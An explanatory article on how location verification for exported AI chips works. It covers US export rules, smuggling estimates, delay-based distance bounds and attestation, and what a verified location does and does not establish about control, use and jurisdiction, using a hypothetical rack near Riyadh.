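# What AI chip location verification certifies when territory and jurisdiction differ

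## Why exported AI chips are controlled and tracked

The United States restricts sales of the most capable AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China. Smugglers have moved large numbers there anyway, so US lawmakers and researchers want a way to find out where a chip went after the sale. Location verification is any method of checking where an exported AI chip physically is. A chip's location does not always determine which law governs it.

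A hypothetical rack of US-designed chips sits in a data hall near Riyadh. The US government has licensed the sale to a named company, with Saudi Arabia as the destination and for a stated purpose. But the hall is in a zone governed by another state's law, as Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would allow. If a check confirms that the rack is near Riyadh, what does that establish about who controls the chips, what they are used for and which state can enforce its rules there? How much of that could change without the rack moving?

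### What the United States controls

An advanced AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or newer B200, is a processor that carries out the huge numbers of multiplications and additions behind AI models in parallel. US rules identify these chips mainly by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is nearly 16,000. The October 2023 rules set the main threshold at 4,800. The official control list classifies these chips as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090.

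The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces these rules, the Export Administration Regulations. The chip controls date from October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes their purpose as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for military and civilian frontier AI.

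A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, with specified goods, parties and purpose. The end user is the party abroad that finally receives and uses the item, not a freight forwarder or reseller who passes it along. The end use is what that party does with the item. A chip is diverted when it goes to a place, user or use that its authorisation does not cover.

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has again required licences for advanced chips bound for its country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, the group for missile-technology concerns, so the Riyadh rack needs a licence. BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that sell large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026)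 presented this as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

Under part 734 of the regulations, an export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country, so the item does not cross a border.

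Suppose the servers in the Riyadh rack came from a factory in Taiwan. Their delivery to Saudi Arabia was then a reexport, and trucking them on to Dubai would be another. If the licensed company hands the rack to the tenant next door, or keeps it but puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, even if the servers never move.

The US keeps jurisdiction over a rack of AI chips after it is exported. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* extends to "all U.S. origin items wherever located". That wording alone could miss many AI chips, because US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but the chips are made elsewhere, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. A further provision therefore covers certain foreign-made goods that are the "direct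 product" of specified US technology or software. For advanced chips, this provision applies to destinations worldwide, and the November 2026 rule did not change that, according to Morrison Foerster.

US agencies summarise the principle as "the law follows the goods". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses the phrase to explain why a foreign reseller is as liable as an American one. But not every movement of an item subject to the regulations needs a licence, and BIS states explicitly that complying with US rules does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law. The Riyadh rack is therefore subject to both the US rules and whatever law governs the hall.

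### How chips reach buyers, and where BIS loses sight of them

Some customers buy AI chips directly from a designer such as Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build the chips into servers, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, or through distributors. Only a few distributors are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors usually sell through resellers rather than directly to the final customer, and these resellers include many small firms around the world.

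Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. A seller must inquire if a transaction shows warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. The foreign reseller remains liable. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but an arrest requires the Justice Department to indict and extradite someone. In practice, BIS would need the cooperation of a foreign company's government to trace chips through that company's books.

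BIS can learn from licence applications and export filings how many chips each recipient has been sent in total, but not what is in a given building today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, though data centres pre-approved under the Data Center Validated End User programme must keep them and report twice a year. For other sites, BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had "no reliable way" of knowing where chips end up after the first export. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap in its resources.

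Smugglers use this stretch of the chain. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says that a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Malaysian authorities intercepted what looks like one such consignment in October 2026. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), the $12.2 million shipment of servers was on its way from one Asian country to another, and the shippers had declared the servers as electric components.

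US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments. Reuters uncovered the tactic, and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discusses it. A device in a crate can reveal a detour in transit, but it is of little use once somebody unpacks the servers.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The figure now in circulation is that "over 450,000" advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner calls it "one estimate" and does not name the source. It is almost certainly *Diversion and resale* (2026), a statistical model from the AI research group Epoch AI, which gives a median of 466,000 chips for those two years. Another possible source is the 452,000 calculated by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. That number is closer, but it measures computing power in H100-equivalents, not the number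 of chips. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, so a single B200 counts as more than one.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| Earlier models, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
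| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |
| Earlier models, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |

The brackets show 90% intervals, and the medians do not add up exactly across years. The earlier models are Zakaria's for 2025 and one for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

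Epoch AI reached its figure by combining two estimates, one based on diversion and one on resale, with more weight on diversion. For the diversion estimate, it compiled every public allegation from indictments and investigative journalism, which covered about 157,000 chips. It lowered that total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between 204 and 12,000), then added a share for deals that bypass the market. The median is 530,000 H100-equivalents for the diversion estimate and 700,000 for the resale estimate.

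The weak point in the estimate is the detection rate, which nobody has the data to settle. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The report gives a plausible range of 10% to 80% in its body and 10% to 60% in one of its notes.

The alleged total also depends heavily on two cases, which account for roughly 130,000 of the 157,000 chips. In one, US prosecutors accuse people at Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, some 50,000 of them were missing. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed,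 and export controls?*), and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI had allowed for this by letting Megaspeed's contribution range from zero to 50,000 chips, but settling whether those chips were smuggled would still shift the total noticeably. The estimate's rough agreement with the earlier models adds little confidence, because Epoch AI took much of its resale calculation from the CNAS model.

Customs records offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap this large in server trade is hard to dismiss. Individually documented shipments total far less. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced 50 consignments worth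 about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and considers this almost certainly an understatement. The evidence therefore reasonably supports an estimate of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, but "over 450,000" is the middle of a very wide range.

All these estimates cover only hardware that physically entered China. They exclude chips that sit lawfully in, say, a Malaysian data centre and serve Chinese customers over the internet. Megaspeed rented out servers this way, and a location check would have found them where they were supposed to be.

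### Ways of checking where a chip is

Proposals for closing the gap, including the Chip Security Act, still a bill in Congress at the end of October 2026, draw on a short list of methods:

- In a physical inspection, an official or auditor visits the data centre and compares serial numbers on the hardware with the records.
- In a mail-in inspection, the owner must send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby office, such as a US embassy, within a day or two.
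- In a video inspection, an auditor watches the racks through fixed cameras or directs a member of staff who walks through the hall with one.
- Inventory tools are programs that report which chips a data centre has installed.
- Satellite positioning relies on GPS signals, which penetrate data-centre walls poorly and which a cheat can imitate.
- Network mapping infers a chip's whereabouts from the networks it connects to.
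- Timing, also known as delay-based or ping-based verification, measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known place, and so limits how far away the chip can be.

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues judged these methods on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspection and timing passed. In all of the more than 10 million scenarios simulated, timing caught at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspection.

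Inspectors can be fooled, too. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly set out dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Verifying location by timing a chip's replies doesn't require an inspector. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can reply only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so this method can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse.

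## What signal timing shows about where a chip is

A trusted server, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, called a challenge, and measures the round-trip time until the reply arrives. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be near the landmark. Distance is only one of many possible causes of a slow reply.

### From a delay to a distance

Let *d* be the straight-line distance between the landmark and the chip, *T* the round-trip time and *v* the highest speed at which a signal could travel. The signal has to cover at least *d* on the way out and at least *d* on the way back, so the trip takes at least 2*d*/*v*. Rearranged, this is the distance bound:

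*d* ≤ *v* × *T* / 2

The round-trip time also includes the chip's own computing time, queues in routers and detours in the cable. These delays make *T* longer and the bound looser, but the chip still can't be farther away than the formula allows. The bound also holds if the signal returns by a different route, because the formula uses only the total time.

The choice of *v* matters because light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum but about 200 km in ordinary glass fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows a distance of 150 km at vacuum speed or 100 km at fibre speed. Researchers commonly use the fibre figure. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) counts about 10 microseconds of round trip for each kilometre of fibre, which is the same speed. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) also uses two thirds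 of the speed of light and calls it conservative.

Fibre speed describes ordinary internet traffic well, but radio signals in air and signals in newer hollow-core fibres travel faster, at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. Only a bound calculated at vacuum speed holds whatever equipment the chip's owner has, so a finding that must stand up against someone who wants to cheat should use vacuum speed. Below, a "strict" distance is one calculated at that speed.

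The strict bound loses some precision because an honest chip usually replies over ordinary fibre, where signals travel at 200 km per millisecond, while the verifier has to allow for 300. Even with a perfectly straight cable and no processing time, the strict radius is one and a half times the true distance. If a chip on ordinary fibre is 100 km from a landmark, the verifier can never confirm that it is less than 150 km away.

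A successful check therefore verifies that the holder of a given chip's key replied at a stated time from inside a circle on the map, centered on a landmark and with a stated radius.

### Riyadh, Dammam and the Chinese border

Whether the circle stays inside one country depends on where the landmark is. The table applies the bound to two Saudi cities. Distances are rounded and measured from the city centres in a straight line over the Earth's surface.

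| Landmark | Round-trip time | Radius at fibre speed | Strict radius | Territory inside the strict radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh | 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Saudi Arabia only |
| Riyadh | 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Also Bahrain, Qatar and most of Kuwait |
| Dammam | 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Part of the Eastern Province, Bahrain and the north-west coast of Qatar |
| Riyadh | 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Most of the Middle East, as far as China's western border |

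The nearest foreign territory to Riyadh is in Bahrain and Qatar, about 400 km to the east. If a chip replies to a landmark in Riyadh within 2 ms, it must therefore be in Saudi Arabia, with 100 km to spare, even if the signal travelled at vacuum speed. The strict radius reaches the border at about 2.7 ms. A data hall near the city should be able to reply faster than that if its internet provider connects it to the landmark fairly directly, since 50 km of fibre adds only half a millisecond.

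Dammam, on the Gulf coast, is a harder case. Manama, Bahrain's capital, is about 55 km away, and the nearest Bahraini island is about 40 km away. At either speed, a 1 ms reply to a Dammam landmark can't show whether the chip is in the Eastern Province or Bahrain. To exclude Bahrain on the strict bound, the reply would have to arrive within about 0.27 ms, which is possible only for a chip very close to the landmark and well connected to it.

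Moving the landmark inland would help a little. Suppose it stood 50 km from Dammam on the side away from Bahrain, about 90 km from the nearest Bahraini island. A chip in the city could answer over straight fibre in 0.5 ms, which gives a strict radius of 75 km. The radius would reach the island at 0.6 ms, leaving 0.1 ms for processing, routers and bends in the cable. A dedicated connection could stay within that limit, but I wouldn't expect ordinary internet traffic to.

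China is much easier to exclude. Its western border is just under 3,000 km from Riyadh, and Kashgar, the nearest large Chinese city, is some 200 km farther. Even from the border, a chip's reply to a Riyadh landmark would take at least roughly 30 ms over ordinary fibre, or about 20 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. Any reply comfortably below 20 ms therefore rules out China, even if it doesn't show which Gulf state the chip is in.

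*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a matching distinction between the general problem of finding a chip anywhere and the narrower one of confirming that it isn't in a restricted country. Brass and Aarne think the narrower version is worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while the general one still has unresolved problems. For the Riyadh rack, timing can answer the narrow question with a wide margin. It can also place the rack in Saudi Arabia if a landmark is close enough, but it can't distinguish data halls that are metres apart.

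### The measurement procedure

A working system needs many landmarks and measurements. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned outline that builds on the IAPS report and shares its title, describes a seven-step procedure.

The operator first places the landmarks, which can be servers rented from cloud companies. It must be able to verify each one's location and trust its timestamps. The outline recommends good coverage in countries that import many chips, and more landmarks near the borders of restricted countries. It also recommends data centres with direct links to the chip owners' internet providers, because private backbone networks can add delay. The operator also needs to consider routing, because in places with less developed infrastructure a provider may send domestic traffic abroad and back, which makes two machines in the same country look far apart.

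The next step is calibration, which converts delays into distances using measurements of the real network instead of the speed of light. The outline takes this method from BFT-PoLoc, a system Sheng and colleagues published in 2024. The landmarks time one another across known distances. The operator then draws a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of the observed pairs below it. Network conditions change, so the operator has to update the curve regularly.

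A calibrated radius is smaller than the physical one but gives less assurance. About one pair of landmarks in twenty was farther apart than the calibration curve allowed, even though no one had a reason to cheat. I would use the calibrated radius to decide which chips to investigate further, and the physical radius to support a claim that a chip was inside a country.

The chip owner then has to let the challenges in, because an ordinary firewall would block them. The chip authenticates itself by signing its reply with a secret key. In most current hardware, the server's main processor handles the exchange and relays the AI chip's signed reply.

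After the first connection, that landmark passes the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of the location the owner claims. Each sends a series of challenges, typically 20, and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion and processing can only add time and an average would include that delay.

Many systems take half the round-trip time as the one-way delay, which assumes, often wrongly, that the network is equally fast in both directions. This can make a calibrated estimate wrong, but it doesn't affect the strict bound. According to the outline, CPV, a 2015 method by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, can account for the difference between directions.

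Each landmark's fastest reply gives a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie in the region where all the circles overlap. Adding a landmark can shrink that region or leave it unchanged. Sheng and colleagues also designed their method to tolerate some landmarks that are faulty or controlled by an adversary.

Other methods estimate a single point. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), Kohls and Diaz find the most likely location from a set of estimated distances using gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. A point is easier to put on a map, but it doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The whole region of possible locations is more useful for determining which country a chip is in, because it shows whether any part of the region crosses a border.

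Finally, the operator repeats the measurement over hours or days and flags a chip only if suspicious readings persist. Before anybody opens an investigation, the operator can also trace the route that the traffic takes or ask the internet provider how its network runs. Repeated measurements also establish each chip's usual delay. If that delay suddenly changes, IAPS notes, somebody may have moved the chip, or the data centre may have changed its connection.

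### How accurate the method has been

The older studies, included here as history, located ordinary internet machines. Abdou and colleagues' CPV (2015) tested a claim that a device was inside a stated region, using triangles formed by the measuring servers. An export authority needs something similar, because it already has a claimed location to test.

Advocates of chip tracking tend to cite accuracy figures from VerLoc (Kohls and Diaz, 2022) and BFT-PoLoc. According to the unsigned outline, VerLoc was accurate to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes, and BFT-PoLoc was similarly precise in the United States with 450 landmarks. Elsewhere the outline gives the VerLoc result as a median error under 100 km, which is a weaker claim because up to half of the estimates could have been off by more than 100 km. Either level of accuracy would be enough to show that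 a chip in Riyadh is in Saudi Arabia, but not a chip in Dammam, which is 40 km from Bahrain.

In 2024, Brass and Aarne gave a much wider range for delay-based methods, from about 10 km to about 1,000 km depending on algorithm and circumstances. A June 2026 test shows how much circumstances matter. Alpay and Alpay rented AI chips in the cloud and checked whether the machines were where the providers claimed.

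The first attempt measured delays between 30 landmarks and a machine claimed to be in Sofia. The smallest circle drawn from those delays had a radius of 3,168 km, which excluded nine cities, from New York to Sydney, but not Reykjavik. Concluding that the machine was in Bulgaria required other evidence about the network.

A test on a server with an Nvidia B200 reversed the direction of measurement and used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. Replies came from 169 devices. One reported a delay of under a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered position, so the register was presumably wrong. That reading was discarded. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the claimed data centre and excluded all 11 false locations tested. The fastest reply took 0.79 ms, which at fibre speed puts the server within 79 km of the device.

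The same approach did worse on a server with an older Nvidia V100. Using 167 devices, it placed the server within 270 km of the declared site, because the nearest reliable device was farther away and its circle had a radius of 298 km. Alpay and Alpay conclude that precision increases with the density of landmarks.

At the speed of light in a vacuum, those two radii grow to about 120 km and 450 km. Around a landmark in Riyadh, the first circle would stay well inside Saudi Arabia and the second would cross into Bahrain and Qatar. Around Dammam, both would include Bahrain. The replies also came from each server's network connection, and timing alone doesn't show which chip was behind that connection.

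The discarded reading shows a risk for anyone building such a system. If a landmark's coordinates are wrong, its circle will be in the wrong place and can by itself exclude the true location. The mistake was obvious among 168 other readings, but it might not be in a region with only three landmarks.

Variation in honest chips' reply times also limits accuracy. A verifier that wants to accept honest chips almost every time has to set its cut-off near their slowest replies. Each millisecond between the fastest honest reply and the cut-off could then conceal about 100 km of extra fibre. Rajaraman and colleagues studied this in November 2026 by simulating a chip with a 5G mobile radio built into its package. The radio connects to a mast on the approved site, so the reply bypasses the owner's server software.

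The experiment ran 1,000 checks in each of 20 simulated radio cells, with the cut-off set so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass. It then lengthened the path with fibre and recorded when the replies began to fail.

| Simulated connection | Median round trip | Gap between cut-off and fastest reply | Distance the gap could conceal | Extra fibre at which every reply failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
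| Ordinary 5G | 40.25 ms | 39.28 ms | 3,928 km | 2,000 km |
| Low-latency 5G | 3.92 ms | 2.60 ms | 260 km | 300 km |

On ordinary 5G, the chip must wait its turn to transmit, and the wait absorbs most of the extra travel time. The low-latency service, which operators run mainly on private industrial networks, offers a turn every 1.25 ms instead of every 10 ms. A known, constant delay does much less harm than a variable one. Adding 1,000 km of fibre between the landmark and the mobile network raised the cut-off to 15.95 ms but hardly changed the gap.

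Repeated checks detected smaller changes than a single check could. With 150 km of extra fibre, only 27% of individual replies failed. But a rule that flagged any chip with at least nine failures in its last 1,000 checks caught all 20 simulated chips with 100 km of extra fibre, after a median of 374 checks, and 14 of 20 with 50 km. It flagged no honest chips. This is the best argument for measuring over days, although 20 simulated chips are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

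According to the paper, a landmark using low-latency 5G could be up to 1,410 km from an honest chip and its timing measurements could still distinguish that chip from a cheating one 3,000 km away whose signal travels at the full speed of light. Riyadh is roughly 3,000 km from the Chinese border, and no part of Saudi Arabia is more than about 1,300 km from Riyadh in a straight line. A single landmark in Riyadh could therefore exclude China for most Saudi sites, although cables run longer than straight lines and the far north-west would probably need a nearer landmark.

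These results come from a simulation with one chip per cell, 300 m from the mast and in clear view of it, with no other traffic. The paper makes no claim about whether a real cell would do better or worse. It also leaves open how a verifier could set the cut-off for a site without interference from the chip's owner.

There is less test evidence for the AI chips that matter for export control. Developers have built a prototype for Nvidia's H100, which Avellar and Grunewald call successful but "rudimentary". Transformer reports that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, as landmarks. So the check can work with an H100 and doesn't need purpose-built landmarks. But neither account gives an error figure. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the method is precise to about 50 miles (80 km). That is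 plausible in a region with many landmarks, given the B200 result, but it isn't a measurement from the prototype.

Nvidia has built its own version, which The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes as optional software that times a chip's communication with servers run by Nvidia. An Nvidia official said only that its location estimates would be on par with those of other internet-based services. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the software, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for emerging cloud providers outside the United States. It covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

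This deployment is far larger than any of the academic tests, but its size is not evidence of accuracy. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the chip's operator installs the software and can disable or remove it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites, so the company evidently doesn't intend to rely on software alone.

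Better evidence on the H100 may come from Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* announces a trial on two servers with eight H100s each, which will test several claims, including where the computing takes place. Lucid sells verification technology, but the host institute will control the attacks on it, and both have agreed to publish the results whatever they are.

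No test of the method in the Gulf appears to have been published. Good results from Europe and the United States don't show how precise it would be there, because precision depends on how many landmarks are nearby and how directly the local networks connect to them. A fairly simple trial would put landmarks in Riyadh, Dammam and Manama, time the replies of servers at known addresses in all three cities, and count how often the estimated regions cross the border. Until then, the claim that timing can place a chip in Saudi Arabia is supported by physics only for data halls near a landmark, and is an extrapolation for the others.

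### Slow replies and silence

Suppose the Riyadh rack normally answers in 2 ms and one day takes 12 ms. The strict radius grows from 300 km to 1,800 km, and the circle, still centred on Riyadh, now includes Cairo and Tehran. The slow reply can't rule those cities out, but it doesn't show where in the circle the rack is.

The same holds for several landmarks. An owner who delays the replies enlarges the circles and the region where they overlap, but the chip's true location remains inside that region. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time one-sided evidence because the owner can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is near Riyadh, but a slow reply to a landmark in Shanghai can't show that it is outside China.

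This protection comes from using overlapping circles. A method that fits a single best point lacks it, because it treats longer delay as longer distance, so congestion or deliberate delay can shift its estimate to a place where the chip has never been.

At a delay of about 133 ms, the strict radius reaches 20,000 km, half the Earth's circumference, so the reply cannot rule out any location on Earth. AI Frontiers suggests that a region this broad could itself be a sign of tampering. The unsigned outline proposes a maximum delay, beyond which the system would measure again.

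That seems to me a sensible reason to look again, but it is weak evidence of smuggling, because chips that are where they should be can also reply slowly. In the simulation of ordinary 5G, chips 300 m from the mast took 27 to 57 ms to reply. A 25 ms reply from the Riyadh rack would be compatible with a chip in western China, but a congested link, a new route through another country or a busy server in the original hall could cause the same delay.

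A licence could still require the owner to produce a fast reply within, say, a week. An owner who failed would have broken that requirement, and an inspector would have good reason to visit. But the authorities wouldn't know from the timing where the chip was.

Even a fast reply is good evidence of a chip's location only if the landmarks are trustworthy and the chip's key has stayed with the chip. A well-funded adversary might be able to undermine either condition.

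Chips that are in transit or switched off send no reply. For these chips, the unsigned outline would have owners report events such as resale and decommissioning, which means relying on the owner's word for those periods. Regular checks shorten the gaps but don't eliminate them. Two fast replies to a Riyadh landmark, a week apart, show that the chip was near Riyadh on both days, but not where it was in between.

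## What attestation shows about which chip is answering

Any computer in Riyadh can send a fast reply to a landmark in Riyadh, so the reply is evidence about the licensed rack only if it comes from one of the rack's chips. A verifier checks this through attestation, in which the chip signs its reply to prove that it holds its own secret key. In some designs, the reply also identifies the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the chip.

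### From a factory key to a signed reply

Attestation uses digital signatures. The chip has a secret key and a matching public key. Producing a valid signature requires the secret key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.

Nvidia has published only part of how its chips do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 server from driver code, patents and intercepted messages. It works roughly as follows:

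1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into the chip. Each chip has a different key, nobody can change it, and only a security processor on the chip can read it.
2. Nvidia signs a certificate, a statement that links the matching public key to that chip. Further certificates lead from there to Nvidia's root certificate, which the verifier has to trust from the start.
3. When the chip starts, it mixes its secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second pair of keys for attestation. A measurement is a short code that changes if the firmware changes. The chip uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key.
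4. The verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the chip puts the nonce into a report and signs the report with its attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the chain of five certificates against its own copy of the root, so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
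6. Finally, the verifier checks the report's signature and compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for approved firmware.

A successful attestation check identifies the chip and its firmware, but Alpay and Alpay point out that Nvidia's attestation contains nothing about where the machine is. Moving the machine doesn't change its keys or firmware. Richardson's proposed internet standard, *Geographic Attestation Results* (2026), treats physical location as something a device can't inherently know and a third party has to supply. The proposal expired in September without being adopted.

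### Why the challenge has to be new

If the owner could predict the verifier's challenges, it could have the chips sign a year's worth of replies in advance, store the replies on an ordinary server in Riyadh and ship the chips to Shanghai. The server would then answer each challenge within 2 ms with a valid signature.

A random nonce prevents this. Richardson's draft uses a 33-byte nonce, which has about 3 × 10⁷⁹ possible values, so nobody can prepare the replies in advance. A signature that covers the nonce can't exist until the nonce has reached the key. If a landmark sends the nonce at time *t*₀ and receives the signature at *t*₁, the nonce must have travelled to the key and the signature must have travelled back between those times. The distance bound therefore applies to the key, not just to some machine on the network.

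For ordinary attestation, a nonce that stays valid for a minute is enough to stop someone from reusing last week's report. Location verification needs a much fresher reply, because a message can travel to the other side of the world and back hundreds of times in a minute. The landmark therefore has to time the signed reply in milliseconds.

### When another processor relays the messages

The owner controls the server's main processor, which relays the chip's messages, and can make it delay or discard them.

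This relay can't make the chip seem closer than it is, as long as the chip signs the nonce and the landmark stops its clock only when the signature arrives. If a server in Riyadh forwarded the challenge to a chip in Shanghai, about 7,200 km away, the round trip between them would take at least 48 ms, even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

The check fails if the server answers the timed message itself and supplies the chip's signature later. The timing then locates the server and the signature identifies the chip, but the server and chip could be in different countries. If they were, a verifier who combined these two correct results would place the chip in the wrong country.

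Alpay and Alpay try to close this gap without a factory key. Their software fingerprints a chip by measuring how long each part of it takes to read different regions of memory. A relay elsewhere can't reproduce the fingerprint. But one full sweep of a B200 took about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal to circle the Earth more than ten times, so a chip in Shanghai could supply the fingerprint while a server in Riyadh answered the pings. The method stores both results in one tamper-evident certificate, but this doesn't show that they came from the same place.

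If the chip signs during the timed exchange, its signing time adds to the round trip. A chip that took 3 ms to sign would exceed the 2.7 ms limit for Riyadh, so it couldn't show that it was in Saudi Arabia unless the verifier corrected for the delay. The verifier could safely subtract the shortest possible signing time only if the owner couldn't make the chip sign faster.

The key that signs the timed challenge should be inside the AI chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chip makers could store a key for each chip in a trusted platform module "or similar solution", but these modules are often separate components on a server's main board. An owner could leave such a board in Riyadh and send the AI chips elsewhere, and the module would still give fast, valid replies.

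### Five claims that are easy to confuse

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that location verification could let owners demonstrate that they still possess their chips and comply with export controls, which is more than the method can show. Avellar and Grunewald are more careful and propose separate checks for a chip's location, its user and its use.

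| Claim | What supports it | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| This key is genuine | Attestation | Nvidia certifies only keys that it has put into chips, and its revocation records are current |
| This chip holds the key | Attestation, indirectly | Nobody has copied the key out of the chip |
| This firmware is running | Attestation | The measurements cover the relevant firmware, and the reference values are correct |
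| The chip is near this landmark | Attestation and timing together | The chip signed the timed challenge, and the landmark's position and clock are correct |
| This organisation controls the chip | Neither | Somebody has to establish it from contracts, ownership records, access logs or an inspection |

Attestation supports the second claim only indirectly, because a signature shows that something holding the key replied. The key is supposed to exist only inside one chip, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access might be able to extract it.

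The measurements cover the chip's firmware and configuration but not the customer's programs, so a chip forecasting the weather and one training a military model could return identical measurements.

The claim most likely to mislead an export authority is that attestation shows who controls the chip. The factory key stays the same when the chip changes hands. If the licensed company in Riyadh sold its rack to the tenant next door, the chips' replies would be as good as before. Even without a sale, one company may own the chips, another may run the servers and a third may rent them. A successful reply shows only that whoever runs the server let the messages through.

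### What a verified location means

Suppose a chip in the rack, called chip X here, signs a new challenge and the reply reaches a Riyadh landmark, L, after 2 ms. Timing and attestation together then justify this sentence:

Chip X was within 300 km of landmark L at some moment in the 2 milliseconds after 09:00:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, provided that several assumptions hold. We assume that Nvidia certified only the key inside chip X as chip X's key, and that this key has never left the chip. We also assume that nobody could predict the challenge or forge the signature, and that L was at its recorded position and timed the exchange correctly.

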